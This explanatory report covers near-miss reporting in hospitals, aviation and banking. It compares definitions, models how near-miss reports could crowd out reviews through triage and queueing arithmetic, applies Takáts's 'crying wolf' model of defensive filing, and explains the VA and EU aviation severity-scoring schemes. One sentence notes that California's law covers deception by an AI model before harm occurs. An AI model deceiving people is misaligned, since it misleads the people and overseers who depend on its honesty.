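# Near Misses as Reportable Incidents: Effects on Review Priorities in Safety Reporting, from Hospitals and Aviation to Frontier AI

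## What is a near miss, and what does a reporting regime do with one?

A safety reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong so that people can work out why and keep them from happening again. Aviation, nuclear power, rail and hospitals have relied on such systems for decades, and lawmakers have begun to require similar reporting from companies that develop advanced AI. Many of these systems cover near misses as well as accidents. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because someone or something intervened.

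Reporting near misses is attractive because people may learn the same lesson from a near miss as from an accident, without anyone being injured. But every report needs review, and expert reviewers are scarce. A duty to report near misses might therefore pull reviewers away from the events that matter most. Whether it does depends a good deal on what people count as a near miss.

### One infusion bag

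A hospital ward might keep bags of plain saline next to similarly packaged bags of concentrated potassium, which can stop a heart. This arrangement is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any event has yet occurred. If a nurse reaches for saline, picks up potassium, reads the label and puts the bag back, the event is a *near miss*. If the nurse had connected the bag and injured the patient, it would have been a *harm event*.

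The nurse's slip is also a *precursor*, meaning a near miss or fault that lies on a known path to a serious accident, because hospitals already know what a wrong potassium bag can do. Picking up saline of a slightly different strength would also be a near miss, but not a precursor, because it would be unlikely to cause serious harm. *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (Woodier, 2023), a doctoral thesis that compares English healthcare with aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power, recounts how seven space shuttles came home with heat tiles damaged by foam debris. Researchers who studied the programme argue that managers took such safe returns as successes and went on to make riskier decisions. Some authors use "precursor" and "near miss" interchangeably, while the International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes between them.

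Some cases are harder to classify because they fall between the bag going back on the shelf and the patient coming to harm, as when the drip runs for a few seconds and nothing happens. A medication-error scale in *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events* separates these cases into categories. Category A covers conditions that could cause an error, such as the dangerous shelf. B is an error that never reaches the patient, C is one that reaches the patient without causing harm, and D is one that requires monitoring or treatment to confirm that no harm followed. Harm begins at E. Nearly everyone counts B as a near miss, but people disagree about C and D.

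### Where the definitions part

The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) defines a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient. The standard reporting formats of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US health department (HHS), use the same criterion. But AHRQ's own primer, *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), uses harm as the test instead. In its example of a near miss, a nurse hands pills to the wrong patient, who notices and refuses them. The *Patient Safety Definitions* of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, give almost the same example but classify it as an incident because the error reached the patient.

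The disagreement extends beyond these two documents. Woodier found 63 general definitions in the healthcare literature, of which 39 stated or implied that a near miss could reach the patient. Working staff seem to hold the opposite view. In a poll with 3,800 respondents that Woodier cites, 88% understood a near miss as an event that had not reached the patient.

The other disagreement is over what has to stop the event. University of Utah Health accepts chance or intervention. Woodier's proposed definition also accepts luck or a person's intervention, but excludes cases where a designed safeguard worked. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission takes nearly the reverse view. In its reporting form's field *What prevented the event from reaching the patient? (Pharmacy)*, pharmacy staff can tick a safeguard that worked, a rescue by the person who made the error or a rescue by a colleague, but there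 is no separate box for luck.

Woodier put four short scenarios about a medication error to 14 people in healthcare and 22 in other safety-critical industries. The table gives the most common answer in each group, with the number of people who chose it.

| What kept the patient from harm | Healthcare (14) | Other industries (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Incident (14) | Incident (22) |
| Luck: the patient did not react to the medicine | Incident (9) | Incident (14) |
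| A nurse stopped the medicine | Near miss (10) | Near miss (14) |
| The computer system prevented the prescription | Near miss (7) | Non-event (21) |

These groups are small, but the last row is striking. People from aviation or nuclear power see a safeguard that works as intended as normal operation rather than a near miss. Industries are not consistent on this, though. One chemical-industry example in the thesis counts the opening of a pressure relief device as a near miss because the vessel might otherwise have burst.

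The choice of definition affects how many near misses are recorded. Prescribing software may block doubtful orders all day, so a hospital that counts every blocked order will record many near misses that a nuclear operator would never record. Some definitions do not require anyone to file a report. One from hospital pharmacy counts any medicine order that a clinician places and then withdraws within ten minutes. Other definitions depend on judgement. In British aviation, two aircraft have had a near miss if a pilot or controller thinks that their distance, positions and speed may have compromised safety.

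Definitions also differ for AI. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act mainly covers harm that has already occurred, while California's law also covers a form of deception by a model before any harm occurs.

### From the ward to the review and back

Once a law, rule or policy requires staff to report near misses, the nurse's slip becomes a *reportable incident*. The nurse noticed it, but many near misses go unnoticed. Woodier cites one study in which nurses watched 500 cataract operations and spotted 25 near misses, and another that checked 115 episodes of bladder-cancer care against a list of expected steps and found near misses in 57% of them. Differences in what the researchers counted probably explain the gap between those rates as much as differences in safety do.

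Next the nurse decides whether to fill in a form about the near miss. Many people don't, for reasons that include fear of blame and a habit of fixing the problem and forgetting it.

If someone submits the form, it goes to *triage*, a short first look to decide whether a report gets a full review and how soon. The potassium bag is hard to triage because its *actual severity*, the harm it did, is zero, while its *potential severity*, the harm it could plausibly have done, is a death. If reviewers sort reports by actual severity, the potassium bag ranks at the bottom with the saline of the wrong strength.

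A *full review* is an analysis of causes that can lead to a recommendation. The report form usually doesn't contain enough information for one, so the reviewer has to ask the people involved. Thomas, Schultz and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the limits of safety reporting systems in health care*, examined 487 Australian reports of patient mix-ups. Only 52 (10.7%) held enough information to classify the type of error behind the event, while 59.1% showed how someone had caught the error.

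The aviation, maritime, rail and nuclear staff whom Woodier interviewed described two ways of learning from near misses. They investigate a selected few, and they code reports by theme so that patterns show up later. One way to use the coded reports is to produce an *aggregate report*, a periodic summary of many similar events.

The next stage is action, which in this case might mean storing potassium in a separate cupboard. One pharmacist told Woodier about a dispensary that had moved drugs with similar-sounding names apart, but English health staff described few actions that changed the workplace in this way. More often, managers wrote a policy or added a check. The last stage is feedback to the nurse, who will remember whether they received any when they next have a near miss to report.

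### The rules around the report

Legislators and regulators have to decide whether reporting is compulsory. In healthcare, near-miss reporting is mostly voluntary, and specialists disagree about whether it should stay voluntary. Woodier cites authors who want a mandate, but also the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who warned that if staff expect a mandate to bring sanctions, they may find ways to interpret an event as not reportable. A regime can combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. European aviation law lists occurrences that people must report, including near collisions, and also requires voluntary reporting systems.

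A reporting system can be *confidential*, meaning the receiving body knows the reporter's name but keeps it from others, or *anonymous*, meaning nobody knows it. Anonymity can increase near-miss reporting. After one hospital system that Woodier describes became anonymous, incident reports rose modestly and near-miss reports rose significantly. But a reviewer cannot call an anonymous nurse back with questions, which matters because so few forms explain the error. How much to tell the public is a separate choice. Nuclear authorities grade events on an international scale from 0 to 7, partly to help explain them to outsiders, while some jurisdictions, according to WHO, protect hospital incident data from disclosure to the courts.

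It also matters whether the body that receives reports can punish people. In Britain the Civil Aviation Authority both regulates aviation and receives the compulsory reports. Pilots and others can instead report human-factors problems to a confidential programme called CHIRP, and a third body investigates accidents and serious incidents. This division gives people who are nervous about reporting to the regulator an alternative, but it may also mean that no single office sees all the reports.

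### What "distorts" could mean

People who say near-miss reporting distorts review priorities could mean that it uses up reviewers' time, draws their attention to the wrong subjects, or misleads people about how safe an organisation is. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. A count of reports alone can't show whether any of them is true, because it leaves out reviewer hours, potential severity and unreported events.

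The complaint about time is usually called *crowding out*. The claim is that reviewers examine serious events later, less thoroughly or not at all because other reports have used up *review capacity*, the expert hours available in a given period. To support it, a researcher would need to show that after near misses became reportable, serious events waited longer for review or fewer of them got a full review, and that nothing similar happened in comparable organisations whose rules had not changed. If waiting times and review quality held steady while near-miss reports multiplied, the claim would fail, at least for that regime.

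Existing testimony does not meet this test. Thomas and colleagues write that the volume of reports leads healthcare organisations to investigate most events superficially, and WHO likewise names volume as a reason why detailed investigation is less common. Both are informed judgements about incidents of every sort, and neither compares the same organisation before and after a change in the rules. Thomas and colleagues also remark that most organisations act only on serious adverse events. If so, near misses may get the superficial reviews while serious cases keep their priority, which is close to the opposite of crowding out. Near misses may also be too few to matter much. An acute hospital organisation in Woodier's study logged about 200 among 24,000 incidents in a year, or 0.8%, and so small a share seems unlikely to take up much of reviewers' time.

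Even an office with time to spare could focus on what people report often instead of what is most dangerous. To test this, researchers can compare the subjects of reviews and recommendations with an independent ranking of danger, based on potential severity and on methods such as direct observation that do not depend on voluntary reports. If reviews follow report numbers even where the danger is low, this would support the concern. Evidence that rare but deadly subjects reliably get reviewed would count against it.

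A rail safety lead, arguing for more reporting, told Woodier that in trend analysis "the more reports received, the more attention an issue is likely to receive". This is one person's account, but the mechanism could misdirect attention. In the Australian sample, five of the 43 types of mix-up made up 60% of the reports, and about half the types turned up three times or fewer. Many of the procedures done on the wrong patient were blood draws, which are common and fairly low in risk. Thomas and colleagues conclude that about 200 reports yield a substantial amount of information, and that there is little new beyond 400. That is a good argument against reading every report, but the last of the 43 types did not appear until reviewers were 76.2% of the way through the data, and they cannot judge from frequency alone whether a type that appears late is trivial or lethal.

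The remaining complaint concerns the people who read the totals. A hospital's near-miss reports double, and its board, or a newspaper, concludes that the place has become more dangerous. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, treats this as a basic problem for hospital leaders, who cannot tell from a rise whether safety is worse or staff are reporting more. The arithmetic is simple:

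reports = events × share of events reported

If 1,000 near misses occur and staff report 10% of them, the system receives 100 reports. If near misses fall to 800 and staff report 25%, it receives 200, so reports double even though safety has improved. Researchers can estimate the share of near misses that staff report by using a *capture rate*, the share of events found by an independent method that also appear in the reporting system. The complaint is valid when decision-makers treat a rise in reports as a decline in safety while independent measures stay flat or improve, but not when those measures also worsen or when decision-makers already know not to judge safety by the number of reports.

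The number of reports can change for reasons that have little to do with danger. Woodier describes a scheme for reporting "close calls" that received 175 reports in three years, then saw a 1,500% increase after its managers began to speak of "good catches" and added incentives. Reports to a transfusion system fell by half when leadership support was missing, and a board that saw only the total might have mistaken the drop for an improvement in safety.

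As'ad proposes that hospitals divide near misses by patient-days. This corrects for a busier ward but not for changes in staff's willingness to report, so the proposal also has leaders read the rate alongside harm events, reporting volume and safety culture surveys. As'ad illustrates the method with synthetic data, so it is still unknown whether leaders who adopt it would misread their numbers less often.

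## How could near-miss reports crowd out the review of serious events?

Suppose a regulator has 400 expert hours a week for incident reports. A full review takes 10 hours, triage takes 10 minutes, and 30 reports of harm events arrive each week. All numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Fully reviewing all 30 reports takes 300 hours, which leaves 100 hours to spare.

Then a new rule makes near misses reportable, and 270 of them arrive each week on top of the 30 harm reports. If reviewers examine 40 of the 300 reports in random order, without triage, on average only about 4 will be harm reports, compared with all 30 before the rule.

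Triage changes this almost completely. A 10-minute look at each of the 300 reports takes 50 hours and leaves 350 hours, enough for 35 full reviews. If staff review the harm events first, they can cover all 30 and still have time for 5 near misses.

Triage also takes time, and with enough reports, triage alone begins to displace harm reviews. Fully reviewing the 30 harm reports leaves the regulator 100 hours a week, enough to triage those 30 reports and 570 near misses. Every 60 near misses beyond that take 10 hours to triage, the time needed for one harm review. At 2,370 near misses a week, triage would take all 400 staff hours, leaving no time for reviews.

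The limit of 570 depends heavily on how busy the regulator already was. If it received 38 harm reports a week instead of 30, the limit would drop to 82. A near-miss rule is therefore much riskier for a regulator close to capacity than for one with slack, so the real workloads of hospitals, aviation authorities and other regulators matter as much as the number of near misses they receive.

### When triage makes mistakes

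Putting harm first is fairly easy because a report usually makes clear whether anyone was hurt, but choosing among the near misses is harder. Suppose that 2% of the 270, or an average of 5.4 a week, deserve a full review because, like the mistaken potassium bag, they could easily have killed someone. Suppose also that triage staff flag 80% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the rest.

They will then flag about 31 reports, of which about 4.3 are near misses that deserve a review and 26.5 are not, so only 14% of the flags are right. Most are wrong because the 10% error rate applies to almost 265 reports, while the 80% success rate applies to about five. The regulator has 5 spare reviews for the 31 flags and can't tell which flags are right, so those reviews will find about 0.7 of the 5.4 serious near misses each week.

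Halving false alarms would help more than detecting every near miss that deserves a review. If staff flagged all of those near misses, the 5 spare reviews would cover about 0.8 of these cases a week. If staff still missed a fifth of them but raised half as many false alarms, the spare reviews would cover 1.2 a week.

The table shows the effect of changing the number of near misses if 2% of them still deserve a review and triage makes the same errors.

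| Near misses a week | Serious ones among them | Hours spent on triage | Reviews left for near misses | Serious ones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 1.5 | 17 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 270 | 5.4 | 50 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 540 | 10.8 | 95 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 570 | 11.4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator finds the largest number of serious near misses when it receives about 73 near-miss reports a week, where it has just enough spare reviews to check every flag. At 540 a week, it receives twice as many serious near misses as at 270 but finds a tenth as many. It reviews all 30 harm events in every row. Near misses therefore crowd out other near misses long before they crowd out harm events, and a manager who checked only that every harm event got a full review would miss this problem.

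### How long each report waits

Delay can also harm the review of a serious event, even if reviewers eventually reach it. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, gives formulas for the average delay. The simplest case has a single server, here one reviewer or team that handles one report at a time. Reports arrive at random at an average rate λ. If S is the length of a review and E denotes an average, the server is busy for a fraction ρ = λE[S] of the time. This fraction must stay below 1, or the queue grows without end.

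A new report may first have to wait for the review already under way. The average time still to run on it, counting zero when the server is idle, is

R = λE[S²] / 2

If the server takes reports first come, first served, the mean wait before a review begins is

W = R / (1 − ρ)

The alternative is *non-preemptive priority*, the rule in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020). The server finishes whatever review is under way, then takes the waiting report with the highest priority. If harm reports come first and alone keep the server busy for a share ρₕ of the time, the mean waits are

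harm reports: W = R / (1 − ρₕ)

near misses: W = R / ((1 − ρₕ)(1 − ρ))

Near misses affect the wait for harm reports only through R, because a harm report waits for at most one near-miss review to finish.

Suppose the regulator's 400 hours come from ten people who each work a 40-hour week and do every review together, so that a review takes one hour. Each week, triage sends 8 near misses to full review, in addition to the 30 harm reports. Ignoring triage time, the mean waits in working hours are as follows.

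| | Harm reports | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| No near misses in the queue | 1.5 | – |
| First come, first served | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harm first | 1.9 | 38 |

Eight extra reviews a week make harm reports wait six times as long under first come, first served, because the team is busy 95% of the time instead of 75%. If the team reviews harm reports first, the extra reviews barely affect their wait. Even if all 270 near misses joined the queue for full review, harm reports would wait only 2 hours on average, although the backlog of near misses would grow indefinitely.

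As a result, the near misses wait almost a working week. One compromise is *accumulating* priority, which multiplies a report's class weight by the time it has waited, so an old near miss eventually overtakes a new harm report. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) applied this rule to waiting times in Canadian emergency departments. Accumulating priority performed best except where strict priority was already good enough or where first come, first served failed.

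### Recognising a serious report on arrival

Prioritising serious events works only if somebody recognises them when the reports arrive. Suppose that 3 of the 30 harm reports look like near misses, perhaps because the patient fell ill after the nurse had filed the form. The regulator reviews the other 27 and has 8 reviews left for the remaining 273 reports. If it picks those 8 at random, the chance that it reviews any of the three is less than one in ten. In the queue, each of the three would wait about 29 hours on average instead of 1.9. That is less than the 38 hours in the table because only 27 reports a week now have priority over them.

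*Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) analyses a related problem, in which a server gives priority to short jobs but a classifier sometimes confuses short jobs with long ones. If too many short jobs are classified as long, the queue may grow as it would under first come, first served, and the main benefit of priority disappears. Classifying long jobs as short does much less damage. The result doesn't carry over directly, because incident reviewers sort by seriousness instead of length and the server in that analysis can interrupt a job. But it is a reason to worry more about serious reports that staff file as routine than about routine reports that they file as serious.

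Staff can also read a form correctly and still review it last, as they would with the potassium bag under a harm-first rule. Pham, Girard and Pronovost (2013), in *What to do with healthcare incident reporting systems*, recommend that hospitals examine incidents to see which occur more often or lead to more harm. A rare but potentially lethal near miss could rank low on both counts. Severity scores and automated triage can catch such reports, but the arithmetic above suggests judging these tools by their false alarms as well as by what they catch.

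### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The example has assumed that 2% of near misses deserve a review, however many are reported. But a reporting rule can also lower that share by changing what people choose to report. The economic theory of this effect comes from banking, where banks must report transactions they suspect are money laundering, and a government agency uses the reports to decide what to investigate. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) formally models what happens when the agency fines banks for failing to report.

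In the model, a bank handles a transaction that has a small chance of being money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction and receive a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report. The agency sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and decides on that basis how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

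A bank that has received a low signal, and so has little reason for suspicion, will still file a report if

chance of laundering after a low signal × chance that the agency uncovers an unreported case × fine > cost of filing

Suppose, again with fictional numbers, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. Monitoring a transaction costs $50 and filing a report costs $100. When reports are informative, the agency learns whether a transaction was laundering for 74% of those that banks report and 1% of the others. The outcome depends on the fine.

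| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering that the agency uncovers |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Does not monitor and files nothing | 9% |
| $0.7 million to $8.9 million | Reports only after a high signal | 67% |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports every transaction | 9% |

If the fine is above $8.9 million, the bank reports even a transaction with a 0.11% chance of being laundering, because staying silent is too risky. The agency then has a report on every transaction. This helps it choose targets no better than having no reports, so it has to spread its effort evenly. Society ends up worse off than with no fine, because the bank has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

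Takáts calls this rise and fall an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in tax theory that shows revenue growing and then shrinking as tax rates rise. In the published version, Takáts (2011) writes that "more reports can mean less information". The number of serious near misses the fictional regulator finds also rises and then falls, but this is because reviewers run out of hours, while in Takáts's model the average quality of reports falls.

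The two problems can add up. If near-miss reports to the regulator double from 270 to 540 because people file them to protect themselves, and none of the extra reports deserves a review, the share of correct flags drops from 14% to 7.5%, on top of the hours lost to triage.

Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record, or a fee for each report. A weak report makes all the others less useful, and the fee would make the bank that files it bear some of that loss. The government could return the fees to the industry. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because an agency that faces greater harm will investigate harder, so a bank that doesn't report is already more likely to be caught.

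A badly drawn rule, like fear of fines, can produce a flood of weak reports. Kellerman's *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma* describes how the Dutch agency introduced a fixed indicator for transactions linked to certain high-risk countries. Reports rose from about 753,000 in 2018 to about 2.46 million in 2019, and 1.92 million of these came from that one indicator. Only 686 of those, or about one in 2,800, turned out to involve suspicious activity. At 10 minutes each, sorting them by hand would have taken about 320,000 hours. The Dutch then adjusted the indicator, and the number of reports fell sharply the next year.

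### Have banks cried wolf?

Takáts offers some evidence from the United States. In 2002, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that receives the reports, began fining institutions for reporting failures. Its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

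The model predicts this, but national totals can't show that weak reports caused the decline. For instance, prosecutors may have changed their priorities, and Takáts has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. He treats his policy proposals as suggestions for debate because the evidence is scattered.

Officials believed that banks were over-reporting. BankersOnline, a trade site, quotes FinCEN's then director, William Fox, as saying that everyone knew "defensive filing", or reporting activity that isn't really suspicious, was happening. But reports can also rise for other reasons. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dirty Money* that banks under pressure to make profits adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminal customers and so lead to more suspicious activity. They find more reports in counties where banks face more competition and earn less. If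 they are right, some of the growth in reports reflects more crime, and we can't tell from the number of reports how much is defensive filing.

Better data on what happens after a report would help. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to produce government-wide data on investigation outcomes.

The best test comes from *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them, and the researchers compared each inspected bank before and after its inspection with similar uninspected banks over the same period. The researchers could also judge how useful each report was, because Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rated the risk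 of every one. If inspections led banks to file needless reports, most of the extra reports should have been low-risk.

Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. The increase was about as large among high-risk reports as among low-risk ones, and the share of high-risk reports did not change significantly. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to action against the bank, such as a reprimand or a fine. In the published version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024) add data on what investigators did with the reports and again find that the increase was not concentrated among poor ones.

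So pressure on reporters does not necessarily dilute what they report. But this is limited evidence against Takáts's model, because reports in the model also improve as fines rise from a low level and get worse only when fines become excessive. Gara and colleagues had too little data to distinguish reprimand letters from heavy fines, so they could not test whether larger penalties would have led banks to report everything.

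Even with a stable mix of reports, reviewers can run short of time. If the intelligence unit receives 18% more reports, the same staff have more to read, even though the average report is as good as before. At the fictional regulator, near misses crowded each other out even though their quality did not fall.

The banks also grade each report from 1 to 5, and these grades changed differently from the unit's ratings. After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they considered high-risk but only 7% more that they considered low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become more worried or may have wanted to look diligent. Either way, a triage system that relied on the banks' grades would have moved more of these reports to the front of the queue, although the unit's ratings gave no indication that they should be there.

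### How well the model fits safety reporting

Several of Takáts's assumptions fit safety reporting quite well. He assumes that a short report can't convey everything the reporter knows, and only about a tenth of the Australian reports of patient mix-ups contained enough information to classify the error. He also assumes that the reporter is unsure, and staff often don't know how badly a near miss could have ended or whether it meets the definition. Finally, banks in his model have to look for suspicious transactions as well as report them. Hospitals and airlines likewise have to notice a near miss before they can report it, and a rule that focuses on filing reports may do little to make them look.

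The assumption about penalties fits much less well. In the model, a bank risks a fine if it stays silent and loses almost nothing by reporting. A bank reports on its customers, but a nurse who reports a near miss is often describing her own mistake, so fear of blame discourages her from reporting. Near-miss reporting in healthcare is also mostly voluntary. Even where it is compulsory, an unreported near miss rarely comes to light, because nobody was hurt and nobody complains. Even a large fine won't produce much defensive reporting if the chance of discovery is close to zero.

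Takáts assumes that nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank at the time, but this changes when machines keep a record. Flight data or computer logs may let a regulator discover an event that an operator never reported, which makes not reporting riskier. The same records can also help an operator show that it had good reason not to report, so they could either increase or reduce defensive reporting. Defensive reporting is most likely where penalties for not reporting are heavy, records make discovery probable, the definition of a reportable event is vague and a report takes almost no effort to file.

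In the model, a report is also useful only for identifying a single transaction. Safety reviewers look for patterns across many reports, so one that would never justify a full review can still add to what they know. A fee or a higher threshold that kept such reports out would save triage time, but it would also remove some of the evidence that a weak defence is failing in many places at once.

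## How do reviewers decide which reports to look at first?

Reviewers can rank reports by actual or potential severity. Ranking by actual severity is quick, but it puts every near miss, even the potassium bag, at the bottom. *RCA2* (2015), a guide to hospital investigations from the US non-profit National Patient Safety Foundation, describes ranking by actual severity as the most common approach in healthcare. Under this approach, a hospital analyses the causes of an event only if it injured a patient.

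The guide recommends ranking by risk instead, which combines how severe the plausible outcome is with how often it is likely to occur. Hospitals can then fix a problem before it injures anyone. But potential severity is partly guesswork. A reviewer can imagine almost any slip on a ward causing a death, and a ranking is useless if every report in it is potentially fatal. A scoring tool therefore has to limit which outcomes reviewers may consider. The US Department of Veterans Affairs does this with fixed definitions of severity, while European aviation authorities count the safeguards that remained between the event and an accident.

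### The Veterans Affairs Safety Assessment Code

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for US military veterans. Its Safety Assessment Code gives each event a score from 1 to 3, and events that score 3 get a full review. The National Patient Safety Foundation reproduces the code as a model for other hospitals and advises them to have one person, not a committee, assign the score within 72 hours.

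The scorer first rates the event's severity. *Catastrophic* covers death and major permanent loss of function, *major* covers lesser permanent damage and injuries that need surgery, *moderate* covers a longer stay or more care for one or two patients, and *minor* covers anything below that. For a near miss, the scorer rates a reasonable worst case. The scorer then estimates how often such an event happens at that hospital, from *frequent* (perhaps several times a year) to *remote* (perhaps once in 5 to 30 years). Hospitals count some events, such as falls with injury, but for others the scorer may have to ask colleagues or make an educated guess.

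| Severity | Score if frequent | Score if occasional, uncommon or remote |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3 | 3 |
| Major | 3 | 2 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 |

The potassium bag is easy to score. A reasonable worst case is the patient's death, which is catastrophic. The catastrophic row contains only 3s, so the scorer doesn't need to know how often nurses pick up the wrong bag.

The guide's example of a minor harm event is a kitchen worker who dropped a large can of vegetables on a toe, broke it and spent five days on leave. The actual severity is moderate, but the potential severity is major because such an accident could cause permanent loss of function. The hospital expects this kind of accident occasionally. The score is 2, so a full review is optional, and the accident ranks below the potassium bag, which hurt nobody.

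The guide scores five sample events this way. The last column shows what each event would score if only its actual severity counted and its probability stayed the same.

| Event | Actual severity | Potential severity | Probability | Score | Score on actual severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, without injury | Minor | Catastrophic | Occasional | 3 | 1 |
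| Heart monitor gives no alarm, and a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order dies | Not applicable | Catastrophic | Uncommon | 3 | None |
| MRI magnet pulls in an oxygen cylinder, which hits nobody | Moderate | Catastrophic | Uncommon | 3 | 1 |
| Can breaks a worker's toe | Moderate | Major | Occasional | 2 | 1 |
| Cleaner finds poisonous plants in a children's waiting room | Minor | Moderate | Uncommon | 1 | 1 |

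Four of the five events tie at 1 on actual severity. The silent monitor event is excluded because the patient died of an existing illness, although the same fault could kill the next patient.

These examples use the worse of actual and potential severity. Under the VA's own instructions, in the National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*, staff score a harm event on the patient's actual condition and use the worst case only for a "close call", the VA's term for a near miss. As a result, an injury can lower the priority of a review. The patient who slid off the shower chair unhurt scores 3, but if he had sprained a wrist and stayed an extra night, his fall would have been a harm event of moderate severity and would have scored 1, or 2 if such falls were frequent.

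New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission's *Consequence Table* (2012) makes the same split, although it lets organisations notify the commission of incidents with high potential severity. The commission's guide, *Hospital and specialist services Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2023* (2023), bases the final rating on the harm the patient experienced, regardless of the number or type of lessons in the review. Taking the worse of the two severities avoids the anomaly.

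A bigger limitation is that the code doesn't rank the 3s. According to the National Patient Safety Foundation, near misses happen 10 to 300 times as often as the harm events they precede. The foundation nevertheless calls fears of an unmanageable workload unwarranted, because a hospital can design its matrix around its resources and review common kinds of near miss, such as falls, in batches every three or six months. The batches probably help more than the matrix, because the VA version gives every potentially fatal event a 3, however rare it is. For each 3, the guide recommends a team of four to six people who meet several times for up to two hours. Five people who met four times for two hours would spend 40 hours in total, not counting interviews.

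### The European Risk Classification Scheme

European aviation authorities have a more detailed scheme, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). It scores an event by the worst accident it was likely to lead to and how close it came to that accident, regardless of the actual outcome.

The scorer starts with the type of accident, such as a mid-air collision, and the number of people it could have killed. For most types, these determine a letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one and E for injuries only. The number depends mostly on the size of the aircraft, so the scorer needs less judgment than when estimating a reasonable worst case.

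Next the scorer works out which safeguards were left. The scheme lists eight barriers in a fixed order and gives each a weight.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| 4. People notice the danger and act | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
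| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (ground damage, excursions and injuries only) | 1 |

The scorer finds the barrier that stopped the accident and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers don't count, because they did not stop the event. The scheme then converts the total to a barrier score from 0 to 9, where a lower score means the event came closer to an accident. A total of 0, which means the accident happened, scores 0, a total of 1 or 2 scores 1, a total of 3 or 4 scores 2, and so on.

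Suppose two airliners, each carrying 150 passengers, are about to collide. Neither the crews nor the controllers notice and the warning system fails, but at the last moment one pilot sees the other aircraft and turns away. The event gets the letter X. Late recovery stopped the accident, which gives a total of 1, or 2 if the scorer thinks the protections were also still in place. Either total gives a barrier score of 1, so the event is an X1, which the scheme colours red for high risk and values at 100,000 points.

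Suppose a drinks trolley tips over and bruises a flight attendant's foot. If the scorer judges that only an injury was possible, the letter is E, and the barrier score is 0 because the injury happened. An E0 is yellow, for intermediate risk, and worth 1,000 points, one-hundredth of the near miss's score.

Each step in the barrier score changes the value tenfold, whereas moving from more than 100 possible deaths to between 20 and 100 only halves it. Mistakes about barriers therefore change the value much more than mistakes about the size of the aircraft. When scorers don't know whether a barrier would have held, the scheme lets them assume that it would have held or failed. If the warning system had saved the two airliners, a scorer who assumed that late recovery and protections were still available would reach a total of 5 and an X3, which is yellow and worth 1,000 points, the same as the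 bruised foot. A scorer who assumed that the protections had failed would reach a total of 4 and an X2, which is red and worth 10,000 points.

Authorities can also add up the points from many events. A hundred bruised feet score as many points as one X1, so a common minor problem can still move up the list, but only after many reports.

### What a risk matrix can hide

A coarse matrix gives very different risks the same score. In the VA code, a type of death that a hospital expects three times a year and one that it expects once in 30 years both score 3, although the first is 90 times as frequent. The matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A major injury that the hospital expects three times in two years scores only 2, but such injuries do more harm over time than the death expected once in 30 years, unless a death is at least 45 times as bad as an injury. The risk analyst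 Louis Anthony Cox has criticised risk matrices in general on both grounds.

The European scheme's colours are consistent with its points. Every red score is worth 5,000 points or more, every yellow one between 50 and 1,000, and every green one 10 or less. But the regulation assigns these values without deriving them from accident rates, so this consistency doesn't show that the values are right.

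The VA matrix's designers made it coarse so that probability, which scorers often have to guess, would have little influence on the score. The Betsy Lehman Center's *How to Use a Safety Assessment Code Matrix*, a short guide from the patient safety agency in Massachusetts, likewise calls probability the most subjective part of the score in most cases. The shower fall, for example, scores 3 whether the scorer rates its probability "occasional" or "uncommon".

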